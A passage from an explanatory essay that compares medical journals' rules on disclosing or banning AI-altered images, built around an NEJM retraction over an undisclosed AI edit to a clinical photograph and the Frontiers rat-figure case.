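According to Manusights, authors must describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the submitted work, identifying the technology and what it produced.

Manusights also provides the evidence of a ban. Its guide cites NEJM's instructions for new manuscripts, which bar authors from using generative AI to "create, alter, add, remove, or fabricate visual content" in scientific or medical images. Moving a ruler with a generative image editor alters the picture, so this rule would cover the Beijing edit whether or not the authors declared it.

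Manusights does not say when NEJM introduced the ban. Manusights wrote or revised its guide after the April retraction, which the guide discusses, and NEJM may have added the rule because of this case. A rule added after the retraction would not have applied to Wang and Mu.

BioRender, a company that makes scientific illustration software, summarises journals' AI policies for authors. It checked NEJM's policy on 6 April 2026, just before publication, and its summary, *New England Journal of Medicine*, records the duty to disclose but no specific wording about images. BioRender still labelled AI images "restricted" and advised authors to contact the editorial office. This suggests that the ban came later, but NEJM has separate editorial policies and instructions for new manuscripts, and BioRender may have looked only at the policies.

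At about the same time, *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) examined the AI policies of NEJM and 31 other journals. It classed NEJM's policy as moderate, meaning that the journal permitted AI and required disclosure. But it put all nine Elsevier journals in its sample in the same class, and Elsevier restricts AI images much more tightly than AI text. A journal classed as moderate could therefore still have banned using AI to alter medical images.

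NEJM's editors mentioned only disclosure in their note. If a ban on AI edits had already existed, they could have cited it as the simplest explanation for the retraction. That omission may be the best clue to the ban's date, and it makes a later ban somewhat more likely, but the date remains uncertain.

How serious the breach was depends on whether NEJM banned AI edits or only required disclosure. If it only required disclosure, Wang and Mu could have submitted the same photograph with a sentence about the tool, and the journal could have printed it, preferably after resolving the problem with the numbers. Their fault was then leaving out that sentence, which a correction could have added. If NEJM already had a ban, their fault was the edit itself. Disclosing it late would not have fixed that, and the journal could have kept the report only by using the original photograph.

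### What other journals allow

NEJM bases its AI policy on the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many medical journals follow. ICMJE added a section on AI to them in January 2026, the month NEJM's call for climate pictures closed. It had already advised disclosure in 2023.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* asks journals to require disclosure at submission and lists image creators among the tools authors should declare. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that users should disclose which tool they used and why. Wang and Mu have explained why they used AI but have not named the tool.

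ICMJE does not ban AI images, but it warns that not disclosing them may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may count as misconduct. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* lists "deceptive manipulation of images" as a kind of falsification, which might not cover an author who altered a picture without meaning to mislead. Journals that follow ICMJE can add their own ban, as NEJM seems to have done at some point.

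Elsevier, the publisher of *The Lancet*, has a more detailed policy. In *Generative AI policies for journals*, it divides images into three categories according to their purpose:

- **Explanatory images**, such as flow charts and conceptual diagrams. Authors may use AI for these if they disclose it in the caption and in a general statement.
- **Research and data images.** AI may help to draw a chart from real data by a reproducible method. It must not create or alter primary images, a group that includes microscopy, X-rays and other scans, and pictures of patients.
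- **Graphical abstracts and cover art.** Authors may not use general-purpose image generators for graphical abstracts, and need permission before they submit AI-generated cover art.

Under Elsevier's policy, the Beijing photograph would count as a primary image. Elsevier forbids authors from using AI even to adjust the brightness, contrast or colour balance of such images, and directs them to established image-processing software instead. It allows AI that is part of the research method, such as AI-assisted imaging, if authors describe its use in the methods section.

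The central sentence of Elsevier's rule is badly worded. It bars AI from altering images of data "that were not directly obtained in the research", and an author with a genuine photograph could read that as an exemption. Elsevier removes the doubt in its FAQ, which gives altering patient images as an example of inappropriate use.

Few policies specifically mention an edit like Wang and Mu's, but the *Generative AI Policy* of Unesa, a university in Surabaya, Indonesia, does. The policy, which shares much of its wording with Elsevier's, forbids authors to use AI to alter images, including by "enhancing, obscuring, moving, removing, or introducing a specific feature". This clearly covers moving a ruler.

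RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, tightened its rules in August 2026. JAMA now prohibits clinical images that authors have created or manipulated with AI, unless the AI was part of a formally disclosed research method. Authors may still adjust brightness or contrast uniformly, or replace the background with a solid colour, if they name the software and its version. They must also keep the unedited originals for review. Editage, which sells services to authors, says the update prohibits uses that JAMA had previously only discouraged or left ambiguous.

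JAMA updated its AI guidance more than three months after the NEJM retraction, but the two may be unconnected. RheumNow and Editage attribute the update mainly to invented references, a surge of AI-assisted opinion pieces and low rates of disclosure. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes JAMA's editors on an unchanged principle, that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether or not they use AI.

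*Nature* announced in 2023 that it would not publish AI-generated images or videos, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. Its editors worried mainly that nobody could verify the data behind such images, but also that the generators did not credit artists. Its publisher, Springer Nature, allows a few exceptions, including images directly about AI research. *Science* at first banned AI text and images, but by February 2024 it allowed them with an editor's permission.

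These rules would have produced different results if Wang and Mu had declared their edit:

| Rule | Could the declared edit have stood? |
|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Yes, if the journal allowed it |
| NEJM, going by the editor's note | Possibly |
| NEJM, going by Manusights | No |
| Elsevier | No |
| JAMA, August 2026 | No |
| *Nature*, 2023 | No, if it counted as an AI-generated image |
| *Science*, by February 2024 | Only with an editor's permission, if it counted as an AI-generated image |

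The condition in the last two rows is a problem. Wang and Mu insist that their ruler was not AI-generated, and an author who thinks that way could conclude that a ban on AI-generated images covers only invented pictures, not a real photograph with one object moved. Journals can avoid this ambiguity by writing "create or alter", as Elsevier does.

### How much the policies vary

A team at Oklahoma State University surveyed journals' AI policies in two medical specialties, collecting the policies between November 2024 and July 2025. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (Kirby, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) covered the top 100 neurology journals. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covered the top 100 endocrinology journals, 84 of which mentioned AI.

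| Policy | Neurology, 100 journals | Endocrinology, 84 journals that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Allows AI image generation | 37 | 50 |
| Prohibits it | 39 | 5 |
| Does not say | 24 | 29 |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 96 | 79 |

Journals agree about disclosure but not about images. But the gap between 39 prohibitions in neurology and five in endocrinology is suspiciously large, because Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley dominate both lists.

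The difference probably comes partly from how the researchers classified the policies. Springer Nature and Elsevier published 43 of the endocrinology journals, and Chen and colleagues describe both publishers as allowing AI images only in narrow circumstances. Yet they recorded only five prohibitions, so they must have counted at least 38 of those 43 journals as allowing AI images or not stating a position. An endocrinology journal listed as allowing AI images may therefore have a policy close to a ban. The neurology team may have classified similar policies as prohibitions. For other AI-generated content, the difference is in the opposite direction, with 77 neurology journals allowing it and only 22 endocrinology journals. This also makes it doubtful that the two teams applied the categories in the same way.

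Both teams asked about image generation, not edits to real photographs. A journal in the "allows" row may accept an AI-drawn diagram but reject a clinical picture with a moved ruler, and one in the "prohibits" row may have no clear rule about that edit. The surveys show how much the wording varies, but not how many journals would have accepted the Beijing photograph.

The more recent study by Kelly and colleagues, from March and April 2026, covered 25 orthopaedic and seven general medical journals. Twenty-nine had an AI policy, and 28 of those required disclosure, but only 66 per cent of the 29 addressed figures and images. The journals also differed on where AI use should be disclosed. Eleven required disclosure in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify a place. One journal that had changed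 publishers still displayed its former publisher's policy, which contradicted the new one.

Disclosure rules also seem to have little effect on what authors do. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of 196 articles in ten leading orthopaedic journals, all of which required authors to disclose AI use. Detection software found AI-generated text in 89.8 per cent of the articles, but only 1.0 per cent disclosed any. The real gap is probably smaller, because detectors wrongly flag some human writing. Kelly and colleagues also suspect that some authors did not know which uses they had to report.

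Chen and colleagues cite a larger study that did not depend on a detector. Of 25,000 manuscripts submitted to biomedical journals, 5.7 per cent disclosed any use of AI, and fewer than 1 per cent disclosed using it in the research methods, including data analysis and image processing. These figures do not measure concealment, because some of the other authors presumably used no AI, and neither study counted undeclared edits to photographs. Still, editors who rely on authors to disclose AI use will probably miss much of it.

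### Why disclosure might be enough

Many uses of AI in pictures are harmless, and a broad ban would prohibit some of them. An AI-drawn flow chart misleads nobody if its content is right. Phones that process pictures automatically are a harder case. A doctor whose phone brightens every picture with a trained model might break Elsevier's rule against AI adjustments to brightness without having edited anything. Under a disclosure rule, the doctor could name the phone and let the editor decide whether it mattered.

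Bans are also hard to enforce. *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023) called the original ban at *Science* "too broad" and possibly "impossible to enforce", in a passage quoted by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. That ban covered text as well as pictures. A ban on altered clinical photographs is easier to enforce because an editor can ask for the original, but detectors are too weak to find the cases where nobody thinks to ask.

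A ban can encourage concealment. According to RheumNow, some authors already avoid disclosing AI use because they fear that editors will hold it against them, and under a ban editors certainly would. Doctors who had already edited their only good photograph would have a strong reason to say nothing. Under a disclosure rule, they could admit the edit and might still get the picture printed, and the editor would know which part to compare with the original.

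A disclosure rule can cover every kind of software, as NEJM's does. It would apply to an author who enlarged a ruler by hand in an ordinary photo editor, while a ban that mentions only generative AI would not.

### Why disclosure might fail

Authors can disclose only the changes they know about. If Wang and Mu had written in their cover letter what they later wrote in the retraction notice, their disclosure would have been honest but incomplete, because the tool had also redrawn some of the numbers and may have redrawn the casts. With ordinary cut-and-paste, the same description could have been complete. This is a good reason to have a stricter rule for generative editors than for older software, even when the author wants to make the same change.

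A caption that discloses an AI edit gives readers a reason to doubt the picture, but unlike the authors, they can't check it against the original. The journal could print both versions, but the original would be the better evidence, and the edited version would add only a neater-looking ruler.

A ban confined to clinical photographs would also inconvenience authors very little. Wang and Mu could have submitted the picture with the crooked ruler, or rotated the whole photograph a few degrees in ordinary software and declared the change. The ban would not cover most of the useful things AI does with pictures, such as drawing diagrams, and Elsevier's categories still allow them. The objection from Kaebnick and colleagues that a ban is too broad therefore applies much less to this one.

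A narrow ban would be no harder to enforce than a disclosure rule, because a dishonest author can ignore both as easily and an editor who cannot detect an edit cannot enforce either. An honest author who knows about a ban will leave the picture alone. By their own account, Wang and Mu were honest but did not know the rules. A plain instruction not to alter clinical photographs with AI would have been easier for them to follow correctly than a request to describe what the software had done.

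The sensible rule for a section like Images in Clinical Medicine is close to JAMA's. It would bar generative edits to the photograph, permit adjustments applied uniformly to the whole image if authors declare them, and require authors to submit the unedited file. Phone photographs need separate wording, which could define the original as the file the phone saved and ask authors what device they used.

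### The rat that passed review

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of research on sperm stem cells by three researchers in Xi'an, China, who had disclosed their use of AI. One figure showed a rat with a penis larger than its body, surrounded by labels such as "testtomcels" and "Dissisilcied". Three other figures, presented as diagrams of cell signalling pathways, contained similar gibberish.

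The authors had disclosed that they made the images with Midjourney, an AI image generator. Frontiers allowed AI tools if authors disclosed them, so they had met a requirement that Wang and Mu failed to meet. The journal also required authors to check such figures for accuracy, but evidently nobody had done so effectively. Readers mocked the figures on social media, and the journal retracted the article within days.

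According to Popular Science, Frontiers reported that one reviewer had asked for changes to the figures and that the authors had not responded. Frontiers published the article anyway. Another reviewer said they had assessed only the science and that the decision about the figures belonged to Frontiers.

This is strong evidence that disclosure alone is not enough. The declaration gave the editors reason to look carefully at figures that were obviously wrong, yet nobody stopped their publication. The errors on the Beijing ruler were much smaller. If Wang and Mu had declared their edit, NEJM's editors might have compared the two photographs, or noted the declaration without checking further.

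The Frontiers case is weaker evidence for a ban. A total ban on AI images would have let the journal reject the figures without judging their quality, if the authors had still disclosed using Midjourney. But a ban on altering clinical photographs would not have applied, because the rat was an illustration and not a record of a real animal. Even Elsevier, which has a strict rule for patient pictures, allows AI to help with certain conceptual illustrations if the authors disclose it. For those illustrations, a journal has to rely on someone who checks the content and has the authority to delay publication until the authors fix it.

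### Whether authors can be expected to know the rules

Wang and Mu said they did not know NEJM's policies, and the surveys give that claim some support. A doctor who sends a picture to three journals in turn may find that one bans AI edits, one allows them with conditions, and one has a policy that does not mention images. The rules also change quickly. ICMJE published its new section in the same month as NEJM's deadline, and JAMA changed its policy seven months later.

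But the rules vary much less on disclosure, which Wang and Mu admit they got wrong. Ninety-six of the 100 neurology journals required it, as did 79 of the 84 endocrinology journals and 28 of the 29 journals with policies in the study by Kelly and colleagues. An author who knew nothing about NEJM's policy could therefore have guessed that it would expect disclosure of an AI edit. Authors also submit a paper to one journal at a time, so they need to know only that journal's policy, which is all Monnerat asks of them.

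The rat figure had also made the risks of AI images familiar in China. In April 2026, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences listed it first in a set of research-integrity cases and explained that the authors had declared the tool but nobody had properly checked the result. That document came too late to help Wang and Mu, who work in hospitals and may never have seen it, but the figure had already been notorious for two years.

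It would be less fair to hold them to a ban. The surveys found no consensus on AI images that would have led them to expect one. BioRender, which reads these policies as part of its business, found no such wording at NEJM 12 days before publication, so if the journal had a ban by then, it was easy to miss.

ICMJE wants journals to tell authors about their AI policies. Its *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors directly whether and how they used AI, and to remember that some will not admit it. It is not publicly known whether NEJM asked Wang and Mu. A general question about AI might not have been enough, since people who think of their edit as straightening a ruler may not think of it as using AI to produce their work.

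Kelly and colleagues propose a more specific check, with every author signing a list of possible AI uses at submission. For a clinical photograph, journals could use the list to ask whether anyone had moved, removed or added anything in the picture after taking it, and with what software. Kelly and colleagues concede that their study cannot show whether clearer requirements make authors more honest. But Wang and Mu say they would have had nothing to hide, and they could hardly have misunderstood a question about moved objects.
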